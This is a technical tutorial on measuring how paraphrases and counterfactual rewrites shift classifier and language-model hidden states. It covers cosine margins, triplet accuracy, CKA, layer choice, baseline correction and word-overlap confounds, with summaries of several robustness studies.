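A tester can measure how much a rewrite changes a model's internal representation of a text by comparing the hidden states for the original and the rewrite. This requires access to those hidden states, so it works for fine-tuned encoders and open language models but not for commercial models that return only text.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier. Use the same weights for every text and turn off dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. With dropout on, one text can produce two different vectors.
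2. Run the original, the paraphrase and the counterfactual rewrite through the classifier separately. For a prompted language model, put all three into the same prompt.
3. Choose one or more layers and read out the token vectors there.
4. Pool the token vectors in the same way for all three texts. Leave out padding, the blank tokens that software adds to make texts in a batch equally long.
5. For each triplet, compute the similarity between the original and the paraphrase, and between the original and the counterfactual rewrite.
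6. Average the results over all triplets and report their spread, for instance as a standard deviation or a histogram.

A useful check is to run some originals twice. Each should have a similarity of 1 with itself, apart from rounding.

The spread matters because classifiers with the same average can behave very differently. For example, one classifier might place the paraphrase 0.10 closer to the original than the counterfactual rewrite in every triplet. Another might place it 0.30 closer in 60% of triplets and 0.20 further away in the other 40%. Both average 0.10, but the second classifier wrongly places the counterfactual rewrite closer in those 40%.

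### Cosine similarity, distance and the similarity margin

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the vectors:

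‖u − v‖ = √Σᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)².

Write h(x), h(p) and h(c) for the pooled vectors of an original, its paraphrase and its counterfactual rewrite. The similarity margin is

m = cos(h(x), h(p)) − cos(h(x), h(c)).

Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets with m > 0, in which the paraphrase is the closer text.

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. The hidden state is (3, 1) for the original, (2.7, 1.5) for the paraphrase and (1, 3) for the counterfactual rewrite. The cosine similarity between the original and the paraphrase is (3 × 2.7 + 1 × 1.5) / (√10 × √9.54), or about 0.98. Between the original and the counterfactual rewrite, it is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10), or 0.60.

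| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Original and counterfactual rewrite | 0.60 | 2.83 |
| Paraphrase and counterfactual rewrite | 0.74 | 2.27 |

The margin is 0.38, and the paraphrase is closer to the original by both measures. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. If the paraphrase were (6, 2), it would point in the same direction as the original and have a cosine of 1, but its distance from the original would be 3.16, further than the counterfactual rewrite. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes the disagreement, since the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v) and both measures rank pairs in the same order.

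The length of the hidden-state vector can still affect the label. If the head is a single layer, doubling the hidden state z doubles w · z, the part of the log odds that depends on the text. If rewriting changes the length of the vectors, testers should therefore also report the unscaled distance.

### Why paraphrase similarity is not enough

A network that maps every text to the same point has a perfect original-paraphrase similarity of 1, but it is useless because no classification head could tell its texts apart. It is the hidden-state equivalent of a classifier that always answers "positive". This failure shows up in the margin, which is zero because the counterfactual rewrite also has a similarity of 1 to the original. Triplet accuracy is 0% for the same reason.

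Milder versions seem to occur in real models. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested models that represent an image and a caption as one vector each, with the cosine between them measuring how well they match. Lee paraphrased the human captions of 40,000 images and separately changed an object, a colour or a number so that the caption no longer fitted the image. The table shows the average absolute change in similarity after a paraphrase, the average fall after a wrong edit, and how often the original caption scored higher than the wrong one, where guessing gives 50%.

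| Model | Change after paraphrase | Fall after wrong edit | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP base (384) | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |

SigLIP large's similarity hardly changed when the caption became wrong, although the model did nearly as well as OpenCLIP on paraphrases. The SigLIP results are surprisingly poor, since these models are good at naming objects in images, which relies on the same similarity scores. Some of the gap may come from how Lee ran them. Even the better models did poorly on numbers. An older CLIP model scored the original caption higher in 95% of object edits but only 66% of number edits.

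### Triplet accuracy in text models

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used triplet accuracy to test 29 embedding models on text alone. These models are networks trained to give similar texts similar vectors. The researchers started with pairs of paraphrases and automatically generated a third sentence for each pair. A parser turned one of the paraphrases into a graph of who does what to whom, a rule changed the graph, and a generator turned the result back into text. They kept only the sentences that an inference model classified, with over 90% confidence, as contradicting the source. Two annotators checked 200 pairs and found a change of meaning in at least 98%.

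The next table shows how often the altered sentence was at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase was.

| Edit | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "big" becomes "small" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "approve" becomes "disapprove" | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | the snake bites the tiger, instead of the reverse | 20.8% |
| Removed detail | the sentence no longer mentions who was bitten | 10.3% |
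| More general word | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

General-purpose embeddings are weakest on antonyms and negation. These edits matter most for sentiment because they are the simplest ways to reverse a film review.

The failure rate also depends on the paraphrases. In one source, the paraphrases used nearly the same words as the originals, and the best model scored 0.95 on a measure that combines triplet accuracy with a similar statistic. In the other source, with freer paraphrases, the same model scored 0.80 and some models scored below 0.40. A tester therefore has to account for word overlap, for example by matching the number of words each rewrite changes, as *Compared to What?* (2026) does.

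Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter rule at every layer of several models. A triplet passes only if the original and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the altered text:

d(x, p) < min{d(x, c), d(p, c)},

where d is the distance between vectors scaled to length 1. If all three distances were random, a third of triplets would pass, compared with half under the simpler rule. The worked example passes, since 0.98 is larger than both 0.60 and 0.74.

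The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and two embedding models. One dataset had 125,000 triplets made from 5,000 factual prompts, and the altered text in each triplet named a different person or place. The embedding models were almost perfect on these. The other dataset had 4,752 image captions. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase was "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the altered version replaced "inside" with "outside". On the captions, the embedding models did best when an edit changed the main object and did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

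These experiments used language models and embedding models rather than classifiers. The same method can be used on classifiers, but the edits may not be suitable. A sentiment classifier doesn't have to distinguish a motorcycle inside a building from one outside, so a low score on such captions would not be a fault. For a classifier, the third text should be a counterfactual rewrite.

### Which tokens to pool

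The vector closest to the label is the classification head's input. BERT adds a special marker at the start of each text, and the head of a fine-tuned classifier usually receives only that marker's vector. Without fine-tuning, this vector summarizes the text's meaning poorly.

Most large language models process text from left to right, so the vector for a marker at the start would contain nothing about the words after it, whereas the last token's vector can draw on all the tokens before it. A prompted classifier predicts the label from the vector of the last token in the whole prompt, so that vector is the natural choice for studying the answer.

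Averaging over all tokens represents the text as a whole better than using only the last token. In the experiments by Rizwan and colleagues, more triplets generally passed with averaging than with the last token, and the advantage was clearer on the factual prompts than on the captions. Averaging was also less sensitive to the choice of instruction. When they tried several instructions with one Gemma model, the layer-by-layer results had a correlation of 0.99 across instructions for averaged vectors, compared with 0.78 for the last token.

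With a prompted classifier, the average should cover only the tokens of the text being classified. In a left-to-right model, the instructions before the text have the same vectors for all three members of a triplet. Including these vectors pushes every similarity towards 1 and shrinks the margin.

### Which layer to compare

The choice of layer can change the result as much as the choice of tokens. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared about 2,000 short English sentences with their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Similarity was low in the early layers, highest in the central layers and lower again in the last layer. Their explanation is that early layers mostly represent words and grammar, which differ between paraphrases, that central layers combine these into a meaning the paraphrases share,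 and that the last layer prepares the next word of output.

The comparison used only the hidden states of each sentence's last three tokens. Averaging them made paraphrases look more alike than joining them end to end, probably because an average discards word order. Using the last token alone gave a similar pattern but a weaker signal.

Rizwan and colleagues found almost the opposite for the middle of the network. With averaged vectors, the share of triplets that passed often dipped in layers about 40% to 60% of the way through the network, then recovered. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from altered texts more reliably. Instruction tuning made little difference up to the middle layers but helped after them.

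The two results are compatible because Acevedo and colleagues compared paraphrases with unrelated sentences, whereas Rizwan and colleagues compared them with sentences that shared most of the original's words. Suppose a middle layer gives the paraphrase a similarity of 0.95 and the counterfactual rewrite 0.97, while a later layer gives them 0.90 and 0.80. The middle layer has the higher paraphrase similarity, but its margin is −0.02, compared with 0.10 in the later layer. A tester who looked only at paraphrase similarity would pick the middle layer, even though the later one better separates paraphrases from counterfactual rewrites.

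Some of the difference may also come from the models. Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity peaked earlier in Gemma 3 than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dipped, and the triplet experiments included Gemma 3.

The safest approach is to compute the margin at every layer and plot it. If testers want to report a single number, the final layer is a reasonable default for questions about the label, because the classification head takes its output as input. For other purposes, testers can choose the layer with the best margin on a separate set of triplets. Choosing it on the test triplets would exaggerate the result, since the best margin among 30 or more layers will be high partly by chance.

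### Comparing whole sets of texts with CKA

Many studies of hidden states use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of comparing pairs. Put the vectors of all the originals into a matrix R, with one row per text, and the vectors of their rewrites into a matrix R′ in the same order. Subtract each column's average, so that every column has a mean of zero. Then

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

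where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the originals and the rewrites form the same pattern, so that texts close together in one set are also close together in the other.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* that CKA treats two sets of hidden states as equivalent if they differ only by a shift, rotation, reflection or change of scale. This is useful for comparing two networks, because their dimensions have no common meaning. For rewrites in a single network, it can hide the change a tester wants to find. If every paraphrase shifted the hidden state by the same amount towards "negative", many labels could change while CKA stayed at 1.

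Counterfactual rewrites show even more clearly that CKA can miss a meaningful change. Suppose one dimension of a classifier's hidden states represents sentiment, and each rewrite reverses the text's value on that dimension and leaves the others alone. Every positive review becomes negative and vice versa, as intended. But this only reflects the whole set of hidden states, so the CKA between the originals and the rewrites is exactly 1, the same as if the edits had done nothing.

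CKA also gives one number for the whole set, so it can't identify a single problem text. If one paraphrase in 1,000 ends up among texts with the opposite label, the score will hardly change, whereas the cosine for that pair will show the problem. A few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate the CKA score too.

One alternative is Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Another is nearest-neighbour overlap, which finds the texts closest to each text in both sets, say the ten closest, and calculates the share that match. Overlap is calculated for each text before averaging, so it can flag individual cases. Acevedo and colleagues used a related measure based on neighbour ranks because earlier work had found that CKA gave very weak signals in high-dimensional data. Their measure is 1 if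 each text's nearest neighbour is the same in both sets, and 0 if the sets are unrelated.

### CKA under typos, substitutions and shuffling

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare GPT-2's hidden states on original and damaged text at each layer. They took 300 Wikipedia passages, cut them to 128 tokens and damaged them in six ways at several strengths. They also measured how the damage affected the output of GPT-2, its three larger versions and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the results for GPT-2's output when about 30% of the text was damaged. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that would have to change to turn the output for the original text into the output for the damaged text. Prediction loss rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token, and was 3.92 on the original text.

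| Change | Output divergence | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

CKA generally fell as the changes got stronger. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. Random tokens raised the prediction loss most but did not produce the lowest CKA, so ranking the changes by CKA gave a different order than ranking them by loss.

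Part of that difference is an artifact of tokenisation. Each row of these matrices represented one token, and a typo can split a word into several tokens, which moves every later token down. CKA then compares tokens that no longer correspond. Chan and colleagues warn that this affects four of the six changes, all except random tokens and shuffling. Classifier testers can largely avoid the problem by pooling each text's token vectors into a single row before computing CKA.

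Chan and colleagues also compared random tokens with tokens chosen to do the most damage at the same positions. With 30% of positions changed, the chosen tokens raised GPT-2's prediction loss to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens, and lowered CKA further. Hidden-state similarity, like the flip rate, therefore depends on whether the tester searched for harmful changes or made random ones.

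### Adding a retrieval test

Raw cosines are hard to compare between models. A cosine of 0.8 may indicate strong similarity in a network where unrelated texts average 0.1, but not in one where they average 0.8. Testers therefore need a random-pair baseline. Another solution is to use ranks. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) changed between 10% and 90% of the content words in each of 3,000 SNLI sentences by substituting synonyms, masking the words or deleting them. They measured the cosine between each sentence and its altered version, then compared the altered version with all 3,000 originals and recorded how often the correct one ranked as the most similar.

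CDAE is a small network that compresses BERT's averaged final-layer vector from 768 numbers to 128. Heydari and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained CDAE to place altered sentences close to their originals and away from other sentences. The table compares it with SimCSE, an established embedding model, when 90% of the content words are changed.

| Change | SimCSE: cosine | SimCSE: right sentence first | CDAE: cosine | CDAE: right sentence first |
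|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.81 | 84% | 0.85 | 91% |
| Masking | 0.71 | 16% | 0.77 | 66% |
| Deletion | 0.67 | 13% | 0.73 | 47% |

The ranking is needed because a model can have a high average cosine and still often rank the wrong sentence first. With synonyms, ordinary BERT's cosine was 0.79, almost the same as SimCSE's 0.81, but BERT ranked the right sentence first only 46% of the time.

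It is less clear whether CDAE's stability is desirable. A sentence that has lost 90% of its content words has usually lost most of its meaning, and a good classifier might well change its answer. CDAE was also trained to treat a sentence as unchanged after most of its content words were removed or replaced, which in the running example could include "enjoyed". Heydari and colleagues did not test counterfactual rewrites or any classification task. A tester could adapt their method by adding the counterfactual rewrites to the pool and using each original as the query. The paraphrase would then have to rank above both the unrelated texts and the counterfactual rewrite.

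### Finding fragile texts without rewriting them

Rewriting and checking texts takes time, so it would help to know in advance which ones are fragile. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, rank texts by how much the network distorts the distances between neighbours. For a text p and a neighbouring text q, they divide the distance at the last layer by the distance at the first:

γ(p, q) = d_last(p, q) / d_first(p, q).

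They measure both distances along a graph that links each text to similar ones. The score for p is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. If the network preserves a distance, γ is 1 and the sum is 2. If it doubles or halves the distance, the sum is 8.125. A high score can therefore mean that the network pulls similar texts apart or pushes different texts together. The second is a local form of the collapse described above.

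Cheng and colleagues tested the ranking by applying the same amount of deletion, insertion and swapping to the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and altered texts for film-review sentences and for MNLI, an inference dataset.

| Model | Reviews: low score | Reviews: high score | MNLI: low score | MNLI: high score |
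|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.991 | 0.871 | 0.990 | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| ALBERT | 0.996 | 0.828 | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.984 |

The hidden states of high-scoring texts moved further in every model, though sometimes only slightly. RoBERTa's most fragile reviews had about the same cosine similarity as BERT's most stable ones, which again suggests that raw values are not comparable between models.

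Simpler rankings were worse at separating stable texts from fragile ones. With a different set of edits to GPT-2's inputs, the gap between the two groups was 0.021 on reviews and 0.027 on MNLI. Ranking by the network's local sensitivity to its input gave gaps of 0.0001 on reviews and 0.015 on MNLI. Ranking by ordinary Euclidean distance gave a gap of 0.002 on MNLI and reversed the order on reviews, where the texts ranked as fragile moved less than those ranked as stable.

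The edits in these tests were not checked paraphrases, and some deletions and swaps may have changed the correct label, so a large movement is not always an error. The ranking is most useful for deciding which texts to rewrite first when looking for failures. Measuring the flip rate only on the highest-scoring texts would probably overstate the rate on ordinary ones, so testers should still estimate the flip rate from a random sample.

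## Correcting similarity scores for word overlap and baseline similarity

Before interpreting raw cosine similarities, a tester needs to correct them for the baseline similarity of unrelated texts, which can be very high. The tester also needs to correct for word overlap, because a paraphrase usually keeps far fewer of the original's words than a counterfactual rewrite does.

### Why unrelated texts can score 0.95

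*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences, at every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. The vectors of all words therefore lie in a narrow cone. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average.

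Averaging the tokens of a text makes the crowding worse. Suppose a share *a* of each token vector's squared length comes from a part common to all tokens, and the rest varies independently. Two random tokens then have a cosine of about *a*. Averaging *n* tokens keeps the common part and shrinks the rest, so two unrelated texts have a cosine of about

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*).

With *a* = 0.5 and 20 tokens per text, that is 0.95. The true figure will usually be lower because tokens in a real text are not independent, but a baseline for single words still can't replace one for whole texts.

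### A few dimensions can decide the score

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, where dimension *i* contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this to find which of the 768 dimensions in four pretrained models produce the high scores. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the remaining dimensions explained the original cosines. For comparison, they included Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

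| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Variance still explained without it | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension out of 768 almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. A single dimension can have this much effect when its values are far larger than the rest, as in XLNet's last layer. One dimension there averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 dimensions add up to about 460.

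The dimensions that dominate the similarity score often have little effect on the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted word probabilities barely changed. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between the dimensions' effect on similarity and their effect on output. Many of these dimensions respond to full stops or to the first position in the text, so a paraphrase that splits one sentence into two could look further from the original just because of the extra full stop.

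### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to measure the random-pair baseline r, the average similarity of unrelated texts in the same model and layer, with the same pooling. Ethayarajh subtracted it from each score. *BERTScore* (2019), a method for scoring generated text, also stretches the result so that identical texts still get 1:

s′ = (s − r) / (1 − r),

where s is the raw score. Its baseline comes from a million pairs of random sentences. Suppose a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.96 to the original, a counterfactual rewrite has 0.97, and random pairs average 0.90. The rescaled scores are 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 and 0.07/0.10 = 0.7.

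The new numbers are easier to read, but the counterfactual rewrite is still closer. Rescaling divides the similarity margin by 1 − r, which here turns −0.01 into −0.10. This can't change the margin's sign, so triplet accuracy stays the same. Rescaling also magnifies noise when r is close to 1. With a baseline of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the raw cosine becomes 0.1.

The other repairs change the vectors, so they can change the order:

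- **Subtracting the mean vector.** Compute the average vector over many texts and subtract it from each one. This removes the part that all texts share.
- **Standardising.** Subtract the mean, then divide each dimension by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies equally.
- **Ranks.** Within each vector, replace the smallest value with 1, the next with 2 and so on, then correlate the ranks. An extreme value counts only as the highest rank. This needs no other texts.

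In an invented example, a model's hidden states have three dimensions, with averages of 7, 0 and 0 and standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1. The first dimension responds to punctuation. The hidden state is (10, 2, 1) for the original, (3, 2, 1) for the paraphrase and (10, −2, 1) for the counterfactual rewrite.

| Measure | Original and paraphrase | Original and counterfactual rewrite |
|---|---|---|
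| Raw cosine | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean | −0.41 | 0.43 |
| Cosine after standardising | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of ranks | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the mean makes the order worse here because the punctuation dimension still varies more than the others. Standardising and ranking both put the paraphrase closer.

Timkey and van Schijndel found the same weakness in real models. They compared each measure with human ratings of word-pair similarity on four datasets. Subtracting the mean helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary widely. Standardising worked best overall, with consistent gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Using ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less. Subtracting the mean and then removing the seven directions of greatest variance generally helped, but not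 in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

After these corrections, the later layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones. A fall in raw similarity towards the end of a network may therefore come from a few dimensions rather than a loss of meaning. Testers who plot the margin layer by layer should do so before and after standardising. They should compute the means and standard deviations from a separate sample of texts, pooled in the same way.

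### Paraphrases and counterfactual rewrites differ in word overlap

None of these repairs corrects for word overlap. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. In the running example, the original and the counterfactual rewrite share seven of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.78, while the original and the paraphrase share one of 17, an overlap of 0.06. If similarity partly depends on shared words, the counterfactual rewrite has a large advantage over the paraphrase.

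There are good reasons to expect this in general-purpose embeddings. When a model averages eight token vectors, replacing one of them moves the average by only an eighth of the change in that token, although the surrounding tokens' vectors also change, so the real shift can be larger. The new word's vector may also be close to the old one's, since embeddings tend to place opposites close together. Training adds to the effect. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that embeddings trained for search must place texts on the same topic close together. This pushes the vector for a text towards a sum of the vectors for its content words. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up close together.

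### The August 2026 audit of embedding thresholds

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured how much of the apparent failure to detect reversals comes from word overlap. The paper studied software that compares two texts by cosine similarity and acts when the score crosses a fixed threshold, for example to check that a rewritten instruction still means the same. One such check, in a working system, approved every rewrite tested, including 56 that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96, and the check rejected only scores below 0.60.

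In the audit's main collection of texts, word overlap with the original averaged about 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for full restatements. Frias compared them on 20 originals using nine encoder set-ups. The reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

Frias at first treated this as a main finding about embeddings, but withdrew that interpretation because the comparison did not separate the effect of meaning from that of word overlap. When both kinds of rewrite had similar overlap, the pattern mostly reversed, and texts with the opposite meaning moved the vector more than texts with the same meaning in 29 of 36 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same texts and related encoders, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent tests would be.

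The next table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the order is always wrong. Each range covers nine set-ups on two tasks: recognising the same hypothesis in other words, and recognising whether a rewrite kept a constraint.

| Pairs that should score higher | Pairs that should score lower | AUROC |
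|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, low overlap | Opposite meaning, high overlap | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same meaning | Opposite meaning, similar overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High overlap | Low overlap, same relation in meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The uncorrected comparison made every encoder look almost perfectly wrong. With word overlap held constant, the median score was about 0.73, so most encoders captured some of the meaning. The working system's set-up scored close to chance, at 0.535 and 0.440. All nine encoders still responded much more strongly to wording than to meaning, although the size of the wording effect depends partly on how far apart Frias set the high and low overlaps.

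No single threshold suited both levels of overlap, as the best one typically differed by 0.26 between them. Frias also tried to repair the working check with a rule that combined cosine with word overlap. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) was 0.750 on one set of texts but 0.533 on a set written separately, where guessing gives 0.5. The relationship between overlap and meaning had changed between writing sessions. A statistical adjustment for overlap that works on one test set may therefore fail on the next, so it is safer to match overlap when writing the texts.

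The audit is small, with ten pairs in each cell of the design and labels from one annotator. One language model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions. The exact ranges could change considerably with more data, but the confound is less likely to change because it follows from how people reverse and reword sentences.

### A four-cell design

Frias separated the two effects by writing four variants of each original, one for each combination of meaning and overlap. For a classifier test, "meaning" becomes the correct label. The running example already provides two of the four variants:

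| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | "I loved every minute of this horror film." (0.78) | "This scary movie kept me entertained from start to finish." (0.06) |
| Opposite label | "I hated every minute of this horror film." (0.78) | "This scary movie kept me yawning from start to finish." (0.06) |

Suppose that the average similarities to the original are 0.99 and 0.96 in the top row, and 0.97 and 0.92 in the bottom row. The usual margin compares the low-overlap paraphrase with the high-overlap counterfactual rewrite: 0.96 − 0.97 = −0.01. Within each column, however, the text with the same label is closer, by 0.02 and 0.04. The average, 0.03, is the label effect. Within each row, the text with higher overlap is closer, by 0.03 and 0.05, an average overlap effect of 0.04. For any four values,

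usual margin = label effect − overlap effect.

Here the margin is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. A negative margin therefore means that overlap has more influence than the label on this set of texts. The model may still be using the label.

To use the design:

1. Write all four variants for every original, without consulting the classifier or any embedding model.
2. Compute the overlap of each variant, and match the two texts in each column for every original separately. Good intentions are not enough. In the first version that Frias wrote by hand, overlap still differed between groups that should have matched, at 0.72 and 0.52.
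3. Relabel all the texts blind, as for any other rewrite.
4. Report the label effect separately for high and low overlap, then the overlap effect. The overlap effect also serves as a check on the measurement, since a score that doesn't respond even to a complete change of wording may be faulty.

If writing all four variants is too much work, the two in the high-overlap column are more useful than the other two. They require only a one-word synonym swap in addition to the usual counterfactual rewrite, but they don't test how the model handles free rewording.

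### Other tests with edits that change meaning

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The task is to decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence and used a language model to keep the result natural. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers added back-translations, which mostly preserved it. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

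BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary question pairs, classified 90.5% of such pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the *PAWS* pairs from the same source. About 31% of these *PAWS* pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have scored almost as well. With about 12,000 *PAWS* pairs added to its training data, BERT reached 85.0% on *PAWS* and did no worse on the ordinary pairs. A simpler model, which encoded each sentence as a bag of single words and adjacent word pairs, improved only from 29% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it captures little context from further away in the sentence.

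The *Sentence Smith* test used closely worded paraphrases from *PAWS* and freer ones from ChatGPT. Li and colleagues measured an average bag-of-words similarity of 0.9 for the *PAWS* paraphrases and 0.4 for the ChatGPT ones. The embedding model LaBSE had the best combined score of all 29 models with the *PAWS* paraphrases, 0.97, but scored only 0.54 with the ChatGPT ones. Some of that drop may come from looser paraphrasing rather than lower word overlap. Performance on the test correlated only moderately with performance on MTEB, a general embedding benchmark (rank correlation 0.54).

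*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested whether similarity measures place a long document closest to a copy with superficial noise, next closest to its summary, and furthest from a version with altered meaning. Five commercial embedding models scored between 0.011 and 0.319 out of 1, while edit distance, which only counts changed characters, scored 0.333.

We can learn little about counterfactual rewrites from these scores. The paper mentions negation, but its detailed description lists only shuffled sentences and shuffled words as changes of meaning. Shuffling leaves word overlap at 100%, and a film review usually keeps its label when its sentences are shuffled. The paper also defines the score in two ways, as the share of documents that meet all three ordering conditions and as the share that meet each condition, averaged over the three. Under the second definition, a measure that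 always met exactly one condition would score 0.333, so the score for edit distance is unimpressive.

*How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 measures on program code and on short programming requests with synonyms, antonyms or negations. Some embedding methods treated opposites as similar up to 99.9% of the time. Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance improved results by 24% to 66% on the same vectors. Since the two measures rank vectors of length 1 identically, the gain must come from differences in vector length or from how the researchers turned distances into scores. Testers shouldn't expect changing the distance measure to solve the overlap problem.

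### A brittleness score

Correcting for the baseline also helps when a tester wants to know whether a model overreacts to small edits. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, reworded 190 search queries and used CLIP models, which match texts with images, to rank about a million video frames for each version. They define instability as the extent to which two rankings differ, with more weight on the top results, and brittleness as

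B = log(instability × D / d),

where d is the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the original and the reworded query, and D is the average distance between different queries. The ratio d/D equals (1 − s)/(1 − r), which is one minus the rescaled similarity s′. A paraphrase with a rescaled similarity of 0.6 has therefore moved 0.4 of the way to an unrelated text.

Synonyms, paraphrases and queries cut down to keywords changed the rankings most, but they also moved the vectors furthest. Brittleness was highest for trivial edits such as punctuation and case, which changed the rankings more than expected from how little they moved the vectors. A high brittleness score can also arise because the distance d is close to zero, so testers should report instability and distance alongside it.

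Tran and Rossetto measured image rankings, not labels, but a tester could adapt the score by using the flip rate as the instability and averaging d over each type of edit. If punctuation edits flip 2% of labels at a relative distance of 0.01, the score is log(2), or 0.7. If paraphrases flip 8% at a relative distance of 0.4, the score is log(0.2), or −1.6. The classifier is less stable under paraphrase, but it overreacts to punctuation edits, which flip more labels relative to their distance.

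### From general-purpose embeddings to a classifier's hidden states

The formulas above hold for any vectors, and the gap in word overlap comes from the rewrites, so both apply to every classifier. The findings about particular models may not. Ethayarajh studied pretrained models without training them on labels, as did Timkey and van Schijndel, and Frias tested ready-made encoders. A fine-tuned BERT starts from the same pretrained weights, so its early layers may well keep the crowding and the dominant dimensions, but none of these papers tested that. A tester can check by computing the random-pair baseline and each dimension's contribution to it.

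Fine-tuning could also make a single baseline misleading. A good sentiment classifier may give reviews with the same label very similar hidden states. Suppose pairs of random reviews have an average similarity of 0.95 when their labels match and 0.20 when they differ. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the baseline is 0.575, and a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.95 gets a rescaled score of 0.88. The score is high even though the paraphrase is no closer to the original than the average review with the same label. Testers should therefore report separate baselines for same-label and different-label pairs.

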